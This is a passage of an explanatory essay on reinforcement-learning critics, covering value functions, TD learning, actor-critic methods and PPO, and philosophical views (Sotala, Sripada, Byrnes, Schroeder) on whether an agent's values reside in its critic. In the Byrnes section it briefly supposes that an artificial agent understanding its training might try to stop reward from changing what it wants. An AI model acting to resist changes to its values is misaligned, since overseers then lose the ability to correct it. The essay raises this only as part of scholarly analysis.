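# Do a Reinforcement Learner's Values Lie in Its Critic?

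## What is a critic, and what does it estimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to make robots walk, and to refine language models. Many reinforcement-learning agents contain a critic, a learned component that takes in the agent's current situation and outputs one number, an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from then on.

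Researchers call the quantity that a critic estimates a "value". In ordinary speech, an agent's values are the things it cares about. The shared word doesn't settle whether a chess program cares about a position when its critic outputs a high number for it. In this report, "the agent's values" will therefore mean what the agent cares about or aims at, and "value estimate" will mean the number that a critic outputs.

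### States, rewards and returns

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the agent's experience into time steps. At each step the agent is in some state, which for most purposes means whatever information it has about its surroundings, and it selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that can be negative. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to each step during training. In an engineered system, a person usually writes this rule.

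The rule can be very simple. A robot that collects empty soda cans might get +1 per can. An agent in a maze often gets −1 for every step before the exit, which favours a quick escape. For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They advise against extra rewards for capturing pieces, because an agent might find a way to capture pieces even if it loses the game. But without those extra rewards, the reward stays at 0 for dozens of moves, and a critic can help the agent tell strong positions from weak ones during that stretch.

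The agent learns to maximise not the next reward but the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes on the second step, and 8.1 if it comes on the third. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 10.

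### Value functions, with an example

The policy is the part of the agent that selects actions. Formally it is a function π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. How much reward lies ahead depends on what the agent will go on to do, so every value function belongs to a particular policy. There are two common kinds:

- V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy from there.
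- Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a once, and follows the policy afterwards.

An example task has two states, A and B, and a goal. In A the agent can advance to B or wait, which leaves it in A. In B it can advance to the goal or wait. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run through the task. All other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.9.

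Suppose the policy is always to advance. An agent in B gets the reward of 10 on the next step, so V(B) = 10. An agent in A gets it one step later, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that waits once in A is still in A one step later, so Q(A, wait) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Similarly, Q(B, wait) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| State | V | Q of advancing | Q of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
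| B | 10 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The last column shows each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Packt's *Actor-critic*, a textbook chapter, expresses the Q of an action as the V of the state plus the action's advantage. Here the policy always advances, so the advantage of advancing is 0, and the advantage of waiting is negative.

The agent gets no reward for anything it does in A, yet V(A) is 9. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses coffee to illustrate the same difference between reward and value. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because it is a necessary step toward drinking the coffee.

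The calculation of V(A) made use of V(B), and this works in general. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here p is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of s′ and r. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy may take and the outcomes that may follow. For a given policy, V is the only function that satisfies the equation.

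Changing the policy changes the values, even though the reward function stays the same. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to decide between advancing and waiting, then V(B) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × V(B), which gives about 9.09. The corresponding equation for A gives about 7.44. If the agent always waits, both values are 0.

### How a critic learns

A critic is a learned approximation of a value function. It can be a table with one entry per state if the task is small, but large tasks have too many states to list, so the critic is usually a neural network. Its first estimates are more or less arbitrary, and training has to correct them.

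One way is to let the episode finish, add up the rewards that actually came, and move the estimate toward that total. Sutton and Barto call this the Monte Carlo approach. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the end. After a single step it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap between them is the TD error, δ:

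δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The update then moves the old estimate by a fraction α of that gap, where α is the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the agent that always advances has a critic that correctly estimates B at 10 but wrongly estimates A at 5. The agent advances from A to B and receives a reward of 0. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate for A is 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The next time, the error is 2 and the estimate rises to 8, then to 8.5, and so on toward 9.

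The accuracy of the correction at A depends on the accuracy of the estimate for B. Had the critic assigned 4 to B instead of 10, the TD error at A would have been 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, and the estimate for A would have dropped to 4.3, further from the truth. The estimate for A would recover only after visits to B, where the reward of 10 arrives, had raised the estimate for B. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it spreads information about reward backward from the states where reward occurs to the states that lead there.

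Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, 20 minutes into the trip, the driver expects another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the car is stuck behind a slow truck, and the driver expects 10 more. TD learning would raise the estimate for the highway exit at once, because the 10 minutes spent plus the 10 still expected make 20, which is 5 more than the original estimate. Monte Carlo learning would update the estimate only after the driver got home. The trip from the exit would by then have taken 23 minutes, so the error would be 8. The elapsed minutes serve as rewards in this example, even though a driver would want fewer of them. Sutton and Barto note that if the aim were to shorten the trip, they would make the numbers negative. For pure prediction the sign does not matter, and the update rule is the same either way.

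Mathematicians have proved that TD learning converges to the true V when the policy is fixed, the estimates are stored in a table, and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. The proofs extend to some simple function approximators, but not to the usual modern case, in which the critic is a deep network and the policy keeps changing while the critic is still learning to evaluate it.

### Actor and critic together

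So far the policy has been fixed, and the critic has only watched. In an actor-critic agent both parts learn. The actor is the policy, and it can select actions without consulting the critic. The critic's estimates come in during training, where they help to determine which actions the policy should take more often. (Other designs, such as Q-learning, choose actions directly from estimates of Q.)

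At each step of the simplest version, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The algorithm computes the TD error from the reward and the critic's estimates for the old and new states, then uses that error to update both the critic and the policy. It shifts the critic's parameters so that the estimate for the old state moves toward the target. It shifts the policy's parameters so that the action just taken becomes more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative.

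Suppose the critic has the correct estimates, 9 and 10, and the agent tries waiting in A. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, which equals the advantage of waiting in the table above, and the policy update makes waiting less likely. With an accurate critic, the TD error estimates the advantage from a single step. The reward on that step was 0, as it would have been for advancing, so all of the guidance came from the critic. Sutton and Barto compare this with conditioned reinforcement in psychology, in which something that reliably predicts a reward, such as money, comes to act as a reward itself.

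A critic can also serve only as a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. Some algorithms train the policy on the full observed return minus a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average policy update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. An estimate of V(s) is a natural baseline, because a return of 9 is better than usual in a state where the agent usually gets 5 and worse than usual where it usually gets 12. Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for estimates used in bootstrapping, which excludes a pure baseline. Many other writers are less strict, and "critic" covers both uses here.

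The actor and the critic can be separate networks or one network with two outputs: a policy head, which gives action probabilities, and a value head, which gives the value estimate. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the shared design is common when the agent sees images. What the network learns for one output can then help with the other, but the same parameters have to serve two objectives, which may require changes that differ in direction and size.

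Training pushes the policy toward actions with a high estimated advantage, while it pushes the critic toward a small squared error between its estimates and a target return. If an agent always waits and never receives a reward, a critic that outputs 0 for every state has zero error, however badly the agent performs.

### Proximal policy optimization

Many experiments on critics use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists PPO among the most popular algorithms for on-policy reinforcement learning, which means learning from actions the current policy has taken.

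PPO works in rounds. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. The algorithm then computes an advantage estimate for every step by adding up TD errors:

Advantage at step t ≈ δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first TD error. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the rewards received minus the critic's estimate for the starting state. If the recording stopped before the episode ended, the critic's estimate for the state where it stopped is added.

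Next, the algorithm makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the policy to favour actions with positive advantages. Repeated passes over the same data can wreck a policy by changing it too much, so PPO limits the incentive to change. Its objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and improvements stop counting once that ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy advanced from A half the time and advancing had a positive advantage, the objective would stop rising once the probability of advancing reached 0.6. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the band at 0.8 to 1.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

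The critic trains on the same batch by regression, minimizing squared error. Its target for each state is the advantage estimate plus the critic's earlier estimate for that state, so the target depends on bootstrapping unless λ is 1. When the policy and critic share a network, PPO combines their objectives into one and weights the critic's error by a coefficient the engineer chooses.

### Four places to look for an agent's values

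An actor-critic agent has at least four parts that someone might point to when asked what it values.

The reward function is the obvious candidate for where an agent's values lie. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. They call rewards "in a sense primary" and value estimates secondary, because value estimates predict rewards. On this view, the agent's values in the A-B-goal task would lie in the rule that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. But that rule belongs to the designer, and the agent receives only the resulting rewards. Haas, drawing on work by Juechems and Summerfield, points out that animals have nothing outside them that assigns rewards. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation, and the brain itself has to treat it as a reward.

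The critic is the second candidate. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary, but they also say that values concern us most when we make and evaluate decisions, because good choices lead to states of high value, not just high immediate reward. In the example, the critic assigns 9 to A and 10 to B. These numbers are part of the trained agent, and they rank situations from worse to better, much as a person's preferences do.

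The policy in the example is just the disposition to advance. Sutton and Barto call the policy the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. Anyone who thinks an agent values what it reliably acts to bring about will look for its values in the policy first.

The fourth candidate is the way a person divides up the world before any reward or estimate comes in. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that some of a person's values lie there. The paper's central case is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now explicitly rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" and not, say, "spicy or mild?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that part of her still holds the old values.

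A reinforcement learner's state space is also such a division, and it limits what the critic can express. If the agent in the example could not tell A from B, the critic would have to give both the same estimate, which would be 9.5 if it were fitted to the observed returns of 9 and 10. The division can also reveal a goal. Aronowitz imagines three machines in the same hedge mazes: one trims the hedges, one finds the way out, and one clears obstacles from the paths. The trimmer has to represent the height of the hedges, while the navigator needs only a floor plan. Someone who saw only these representations could guess which machine had which job.

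But Aronowitz's argument is mainly about people. Culture, language and personal history shape how people divide up their options, and not all of this influence depends on what they currently find rewarding. She accepts that when an engineer fixes the reward first and then picks the state space that serves it best, as with the maze navigator, the state space merely reflects values that lie in the reward signal. Her argument so leaves the fourth candidate weaker than the other three for many artificial agents, though this candidate could matter for agents that learn their own way of dividing up the world.

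In the worked example, the reward function gives a reward for reaching the goal, the critic's estimates rise as the agent gets closer, the policy moves the agent toward the goal, and the state space includes the steps on the way. Because all four parts fit together, we can't tell from the example which of them, if any, holds what the agent cares about. The critic's 9 for state A might measure how much the agent values being there, or it might only predict that an agent that always advances will get a reward of 10 in two steps.

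## Why might an agent's values lie in its critic?

Most writers who connect values with critics start from the human brain. They think the brain learns something like a value function, and that a person's likes, fears and ideals are at least partly outputs of that function. If they are right about people, then the 9 that a critic assigns to state A in the worked example might be a very simple case of caring about something.

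None of these writers argues in exactly the following steps, but their shared reasoning comes to this:

1. A critic ranks options of very different kinds on one scale.
2. It extends that ranking to situations the agent has never met.
3. The ranking guides what the agent chooses.
4. Whatever part of an agent does all this holds what the agent cares about.

Together, the premises would imply that an agent's values lie in its critic. Evidence about brains and programs can support or weaken the first three. The fourth is about what caring is, and even philosophers who explain desire in terms of reward disagree about it.

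### From preferences to a value function

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) tries to define what an AI system built to learn human values and act on them would have to learn. Economists treat values as preferences, which they define as rules that map the state of a person and the world to a choice. Sotala objects that this definition ignores everything that happens between the state and the choice.

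In one of his examples, a test, a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and then receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Someone who recorded only their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Preferences also give little guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the airplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. A record of people's earlier preferences about land would not have helped, because nobody had needed a preference about planes. But someone who knew why people cared about owning land could see that a plane far overhead took away very little of what they valued.

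Sotala explains human values in terms of reinforcement learning. Evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but no animal can observe its own lifetime success at this, so animals evolved to receive rewards for things that tended to help, such as eating. The brain then learns which situations lead to reward, groups similar situations under a concept, and attaches a good or bad feeling to the concept. Sotala defines human values as concepts of this kind, which people come to value "for their own sake". On this account, the feelings would store the brain's value function, or at least part of it.

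Valuing things "for their own sake" involves more than the textbook value function describes. An accurate critic would lower its estimate for grinding coffee beans as soon as grinding stopped leading to coffee. Sotala's account requires the feeling to stay attached to the concept even then. For example, a child might learn to like honesty because adults reward it, and still value honesty decades later when it costs money. A critic that changed slowly could behave like this, but the definition of a value function doesn't require it.

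### One scale for different goods

Someone choosing between a well-paid job in another country and a worse one near family has to weigh money against time with family. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that people often make such choices using a common currency of value, a single continuous scale that represents how good each option is and not merely which is better. The argument is part of a broader theory, valuationism, which Sripada presented in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, summarises valuationism as the view that minds have simple representations of expected value, which steer behaviour without needing concepts.

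The best-known evidence that brains learn such representations concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to other neurons. Researchers in the 1990s found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely matches the TD error, as Haas (2023) recounts in *The Evaluative Mind*.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, which brings a reward of 1. If we ignore discounting and all of the mouse's estimates start at 0, the TD error when the cheese first arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for the sound goes up. After enough repetitions, that estimate reaches 1. The cheese then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the mouse fully expected it. The sound, which still comes without warning, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Dopamine neurons in real animals show roughly this pattern, responding at first to the food and later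 to the signal that predicts it.

This is good evidence that the brain learns the way a critic does. It's weaker evidence about where an animal's values lie, because the dopamine signal matches the correction to the estimate, not the estimate itself. The most precise recordings also come from animals waiting a few seconds for food or drink. The same mechanism may be at work when a person cares about freedom or justice, but that is an extrapolation.

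Sripada cites brain-scan studies that cover a wider range of goods, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. In these studies, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of what people are offered and helps to predict what they choose.

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain represents value in this sense. Many neurons' activity varies with the value researchers estimate in a particular task, but the neurons could be doing something else. One of their arguments, which Sripada discusses at length, concerns policy-gradient algorithms. Some of these learn a policy directly from returns without estimating any values. Such an algorithm can learn to play each move in rock, paper, scissors a third of the time. These probabilities determine how often the agent makes each move, but they don't measure how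 good the move is.

Sripada replies that the algorithm still needs a common scale while it learns. The algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to a high cumulative reward and lowers the probability of the rest, whether the reward came from food or from safety. This answers the part of the objection about a common currency, but it gives little support to the view that values lie in the critic, because the scale here is the cumulative reward itself. Any reinforcement learner gets such a scale from its reward function, whether or not it has a critic.

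People may also have more than one system that evaluates options. Sripada imagines a planning system that scores option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit-like system recommends B without giving it a score that could be compared with the 12. He proposes that the brain estimates how much it would gain from trusting each system, given how accurate the system has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes. He cites experiments in which people rely more on careful planning when larger rewards are at stake, but only if planning improves their results. So people may have a common currency without having one critic that scores every option.

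### Situations the agent has never met

A table of past results has no entry for a new option. A neural network gives an output for any input, and it can give similar outputs for situations that are alike in ways that matter for reward. Sotala points to a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games by estimating the value of each action. In Space Invaders, the network's internal activity was more similar for screens that looked different but had similar value estimates than for screens that looked alike but had different estimates. Sotala describes this as a primitive space of concepts.

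He finds the same kind of spread in human fear. A person who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about occasions when someone might suggest the zoo, such as a lunch with friends, and then about whatever leads to those occasions. Bootstrapping would carry the badness of snakes back to the lunch, just as it carried the value of the goal back to B and then to A in the worked example.

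Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the example of learning to drive in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A teenager can learn in about ten hours, without a teacher who scores every turn of the wheel. Sutskever attributes this to a value function that teenagers already have, a general sense of how well or badly they are doing. He thinks the human value function is extremely robust, "with a few exceptions around addiction". He offered this as an analogy and cited no measurements.

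Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but in one experiment, rats that were short of salt began to want it before they had tasted it in that condition. Sotala takes this as a sign that the brain recalculates value to suit the body's state. A critic trained only on TD errors could not easily do that. Its estimate for the salty option would stay low until the rat had tried salt while deprived of it and found it rewarding.

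Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI modelled on the brain might behave, proposes a two-layer mechanism in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Learned predictors estimate what a plan will lead to, such as a mouthful of salt. Inborn circuits then use information from the body to determine how attractive that result is at the moment. If the rats' brains work this way, their sudden desire for salt comes from the inborn circuits rather than from a learned estimate of value, and the learned part contributes only the prediction that there will be salt.

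### How value estimates guide choice

Byrnes nevertheless gives the learned value function a central place in his account of desire. The account concerns model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to plan. In outline, and leaving out the second layer, a decision goes like this:

1. A thought or plan comes to mind, such as spending the evening at a karaoke bar.
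2. The value function gives the plan a score, based on what the agent expects to happen.
3. A plan with a high score stays in mind and starts to control behaviour. A plan with a low score drops out, and another takes its place.
4. If the agent carries out the plan, it receives a reward, and the learning rule moves the score toward what actually happened.

If the karaoke evening is embarrassing, its score falls. The next week, the person may still consider karaoke but is more likely to choose a quiet dinner instead.

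Byrnes compares the whole system to an agent with desires, plus a small demon that keeps editing those desires to match the reward. The agent can't use the reward function to find out in advance how rewarding an evening of karaoke would be, so it has to choose based on the critic's learned estimates. This is probably the best reason to look for an agent's values in the critic rather than in the reward function.

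It also explains how an agent could learn from reward without wanting reward. In Byrnes's example, a child learns that eating candy is followed by reward, and the thought of candy becomes attractive. Later the child learns that certain signals in the brain accompany the pleasure. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so there is no TD error when the reward arrives, and the thought of those signals doesn't become attractive in its own right. Byrnes allows that an agent might also come to want the reward signal, but he expects this to be one desire among many.

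If an agent's desires lie in its value function, the agent may have views about the learning process that changes those desires. Byrnes, for example, wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An artificial agent that understood its own training might likewise try to prevent reward from changing what it wants.

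However, Byrnes's account makes the third premise nearly true by definition. He counts as a desire anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both, so the wish to get out of debt and the craving for another cigarette are both desires. He accepts that this makes "the brain chooses the more desirable plan" almost a tautology. But when people talk about someone's values, they often include the wish to get out of debt and leave out the craving.

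Haas also connects valuation with choice, arguing that the mind constantly rates things as better or worse in order to select among them, even in perception. When researchers show a different image to each eye, people see the two images in alternation, and an image tends to dominate if it is associated with reward and lose out if it is associated with punishment. Haas defends only the claim that evaluation is widespread in the mind, not the stronger claim that it comes before perception and thought. Her notion of valuation covers both reward and expected value, so it doesn't single out the critic. She adds that valuation depends on goals. For example, coffee is valuable to someone who wants a productive morning but not to someone who wants to sleep. If the goal has to be in place before anything can be rated, the ratings can't fully account for what the person cares about.

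Sutskever told Patel about a man who, as he recalled, had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something almost like a value function, and asked what emotions would correspond to in machine learning. "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever answered, though he didn't think there was a great analogy. Later he said, more cautiously, that emotions may modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has fixed. The case suggests that intelligence without evaluation leaves a person unable to choose. But it is one case told from memory, and the brain damage may have removed more than emotion.

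In the same conversation, Sutskever said that anything that can be done with a value function can also be done without one, only more slowly. He was talking about training AI systems, where a value function can show that an approach is failing long before the final result comes in. On this description, the critic is an aid to learning. Sripada makes the related point that actor-critic agents use their common currency only while they learn.

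Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the agent's design. In Byrnes's model-based agent, the value function scores each plan before the agent acts on it. In an ordinary PPO agent, the critic influences the policy throughout training, but deleting the critic afterwards would not change the agent's choices.

The difference matters because some people hope to read and change an agent's values through its critic. If almost all of an agent's behaviour depended on one component that scored its thoughts, engineers could find out what the agent wanted by bringing a concept such as "human flourishing" to its attention and reading the score. They might also change what it wanted by raising the score. Byrnes suggests that, with good enough interpretability tools, engineers could find the agent's concept of its own reward signal and fix its desirability at neutral. They would still have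 to find the right concept in an unlabelled network and decide which concepts deserved a high score. In the PPO agent, editing the critic after training would not change its behaviour.

### Why Sripada looks to the reward function

Sripada thinks value estimates play a large part in human decisions, but he doesn't think they contain an agent's ultimate aims. In a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he describes the reward function as the agent's "North Star", which determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. Value estimates predict how much of that the agent will get.

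Sripada's example is an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident, or because it wrongly believes that the path to the grapes leads to cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will choose the cheese. Sripada adds that the agent can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which all its learning counts as success or failure.

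On this view, a critic that scored grapes above cheese would be wrong, whereas on Byrnes's view, an agent with such a critic would want grapes, at least until reward corrected the critic. The two writers agree on much about how desires arise. Byrnes writes in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function. But knowing where a desire came from doesn't tell us where it resides now. A person may have learned to love chess because a parent praised every win, and still love it long after the parent has died.

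### The heroin objection

Heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people don't want to take it. This seems to count against the idea that a person's values lie in the critic. If scientists could study someone's reward circuitry in isolation, they would conclude that heroin was among the things the person wanted most. To find out that the person didn't want it, they would have to look at what the rest of the brain had learned. An objector may conclude that the aversion is stored in the actor, which a lifetime of rewards has trained to avoid drugs.

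The objection uses "critic" to mean the reward circuitry. Heroin in the bloodstream would excite the system that registers reward, but a critic also takes account of what comes later, so it can give heroin a very low score. If, for example, the drug brings a reward of 50 on the first step and −10 on every step after that, as the user loses health, money and friends, then with γ = 0.9 the discounted later losses add up to −90. An accurate critic would therefore rate taking heroin at 50 − 90 = −40, despite the large first reward. Even if the long-run return were positive, the critic of someone who had never tried heroin might still rate it low, because it would have learned only from warnings and from seeing other people's lives.

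In either case the reward system would respond strongly to heroin, the critic gives it a low estimate, and the person's behaviour matches that estimate. Some people who want to stay off heroin go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, so that heroin will no longer reward them. De Font-Reaulx would add that people can treat an artificial source of reward as misleading evidence about what is good, much as they discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

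A defender of the critic can accept the facts about heroin and still hold that values lie in the critic. When a person thinks through what would happen after taking the drug, the critic scores that outcome as bad. The score may be high if the person thinks only of the first hour, and low if they also think of withdrawal. Byrnes expects this inconsistency, because a plan's appeal can depend on how the agent thinks about it. The defender can also accept that people often act from habit without consulting any estimate, but point out that the critic helped to train those habits.

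The heroin case counts against finding a person's values in the reward circuitry, but it doesn't help us choose between the critic and the actor, since both would keep the person away from the drug. Choosing between them requires an agent whose critic and actor favour different things. Researchers have looked for this difference in artificial agents, such as one that plays the video game CoinRun.

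A person who is already addicted is a harder case for the view that values lie in the critic. Repeated use has raised the critic's value estimate for heroin, and the person keeps taking it while wishing to be free of the craving. If values are whatever the critic scores highly, this person values heroin. Sotala acknowledges the problem and cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showing that wanting and liking involve distinct brain processes, so people can crave what they do not enjoy. He tentatively answers that the values that matter most are the ones that involve liking, which would exclude a craving the addict no longer enjoys. But then a high value estimate is not enough to make something one of a person's values, even if it guides the person's choices.

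## Do reward-based theories of desire point to the reward signal or to the critic?

The case for the critic assumes that whatever guides an agent's choices also contains the agent's values. Some philosophers who explain desire in terms of reward learning would disagree. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that people want the things that their brains treat as rewards. On his view, the brain's predictions of reward are not themselves desires. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts most of this theory but argues that the predictions are the desires. We should look for artificial agents' values in the reward signal if Schroeder's theory applies to them, and in something like the critic if Pober's does.

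Both theories are about intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. A person who wants money only to buy food has an instrumental desire for the money. Philosophers also recognise realizer desires. For example, someone who wants to be civil may want to avoid shouting at a noisy drunk, because this is an instance of civility rather than a means to it.

### Action, pleasure and reward

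The three faces in Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* are desire's links with action, pleasure and reward. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy it, and become more likely to repeat whatever got them the tea. Schroeder asks which of these links makes a state of mind a desire, and which only reflect desire's usual effects.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. But people can have the disposition without the desire. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may end up serving that way. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. People may also want something they aren't disposed to bring about, such as for a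 committee to decide in their favour regardless of anything they do.

Tan (2019) also argues against explaining desire by pleasure in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, an undergraduate thesis that defends Schroeder's theory and applies it to computer programs. Tan cites a 1991 experiment in which people with a history of heroin addiction could earn further injections by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that gave them no pleasure and that they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. The experiment is good evidence that something can work as a reward without bringing pleasure, but it doesn't separate reward from action, because the lever presses were the evidence that the dose was a reward.

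Tan uses the Weather Watchers, creatures imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson, to separate those two. They can't move, but they delight in sunshine and despair at storms. They seem to want good weather, although they have no disposition to do anything about it. Strawson took them to support a theory based on pleasure, and they fit that theory at least as well as they fit Schroeder's.

### A definition in terms of learning

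According to Schroeder, to desire P intrinsically is to be able to represent P and to use that ability to constitute P as a reward. A person constitutes P as a reward if representing P as happening helps to produce a learning signal, which strengthens whatever the person was doing, perceiving or thinking just before. *In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2014) shortens the definition to "to constitute P as a reward". Aversions work the same way, with punishment in place of reward.

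Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan's partner steps toward him, he takes a matching step back, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to make the right step next time. In that case, the smile was a reward, so Juan wanted it. He probably wanted it as an instance of his partner's approval, which he wants for its own sake.

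The theory is about standing desires, the kind a person still has while asleep. An occurrent desire is one that is having some effect at the moment. Juan has a standing desire for approval if his brain is organised so that a representation of approval would produce a learning signal whenever it occurred. Pober compares the standing desire to a light bulb that is connected to a switch and is there whether or not it is lit.

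One complication for reward-based theories is that a learning signal can occur without a reward. In the worked example with states A and B and a goal, arriving at B can produce a positive TD error because the estimate for B is high, even though the reward for that step is 0. If everything that produced a learning signal were a reward, the agent would want to be in B for its own sake.

*Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains a condition in his theory that rules this out. A representation counts as an intrinsic desire only if it could keep producing reward signals without its links to representations of other things. State B fails this test. If the designer removed the reward at the goal, the estimate for B would sink toward 0, and arriving there would stop producing positive errors. The reward of 10 at the goal doesn't depend on a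 link to anything else. The condition therefore includes r in the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), but excludes V(s′), the critic's estimate for the next state.

### Desire as a natural kind

Schroeder holds that learning is the essence of desire, though hardly anyone thinks of learning when they think of wanting. He defends this by arguing that desire is a natural kind, a category like water or gold. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water. Similarly, action and pleasure may help us recognise desires without being part of what desires are.

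Schroeder therefore looks for the common cause of desire's familiar effects, and finds it in the brain's reward system. Two groups of cells in the midbrain send signals to areas that control movement and to areas involved in feeling. As evidence, Tan notes that severe Parkinson's disease kills these cells and can leave patients completely paralysed, even if they believe it would be best to move. Tan also notes that rats that have lost most of these cells still enjoy sugar, so the system causes pleasure but is not where pleasure occurs. Schroeder concludes that the system itself performs a form of learning.

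In his review of the later book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Richard Holton accepts that people may need the dopamine system to act on any desire, but he objects that this doesn't mean every desire is located there. Some desires might come from judgments about what would be best, and depend on the reward system only to produce movement.

The review of *Three Faces of Desire* raises two further objections. First, Schroeder's argument combines two meanings of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something the recipient wants, usually given in return for effort, while in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Unless these are the same thing, a discovery about reinforcement may tell us little about desire. Second, because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder has to treat the desire for food as instrumental, aimed at steady blood sugar and similar bodily states.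 The reviewer doubts that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants steady blood sugar for its own sake.

### What is left for the critic

Pober describes the reward system as continuously computing two quantities. The received-reward stream registers how much reward the organism is getting now, and the expected-reward stream how much it is about to get. These roughly correspond to the reward r and the critic's estimate V, although a critic usually looks further ahead than the next moment.

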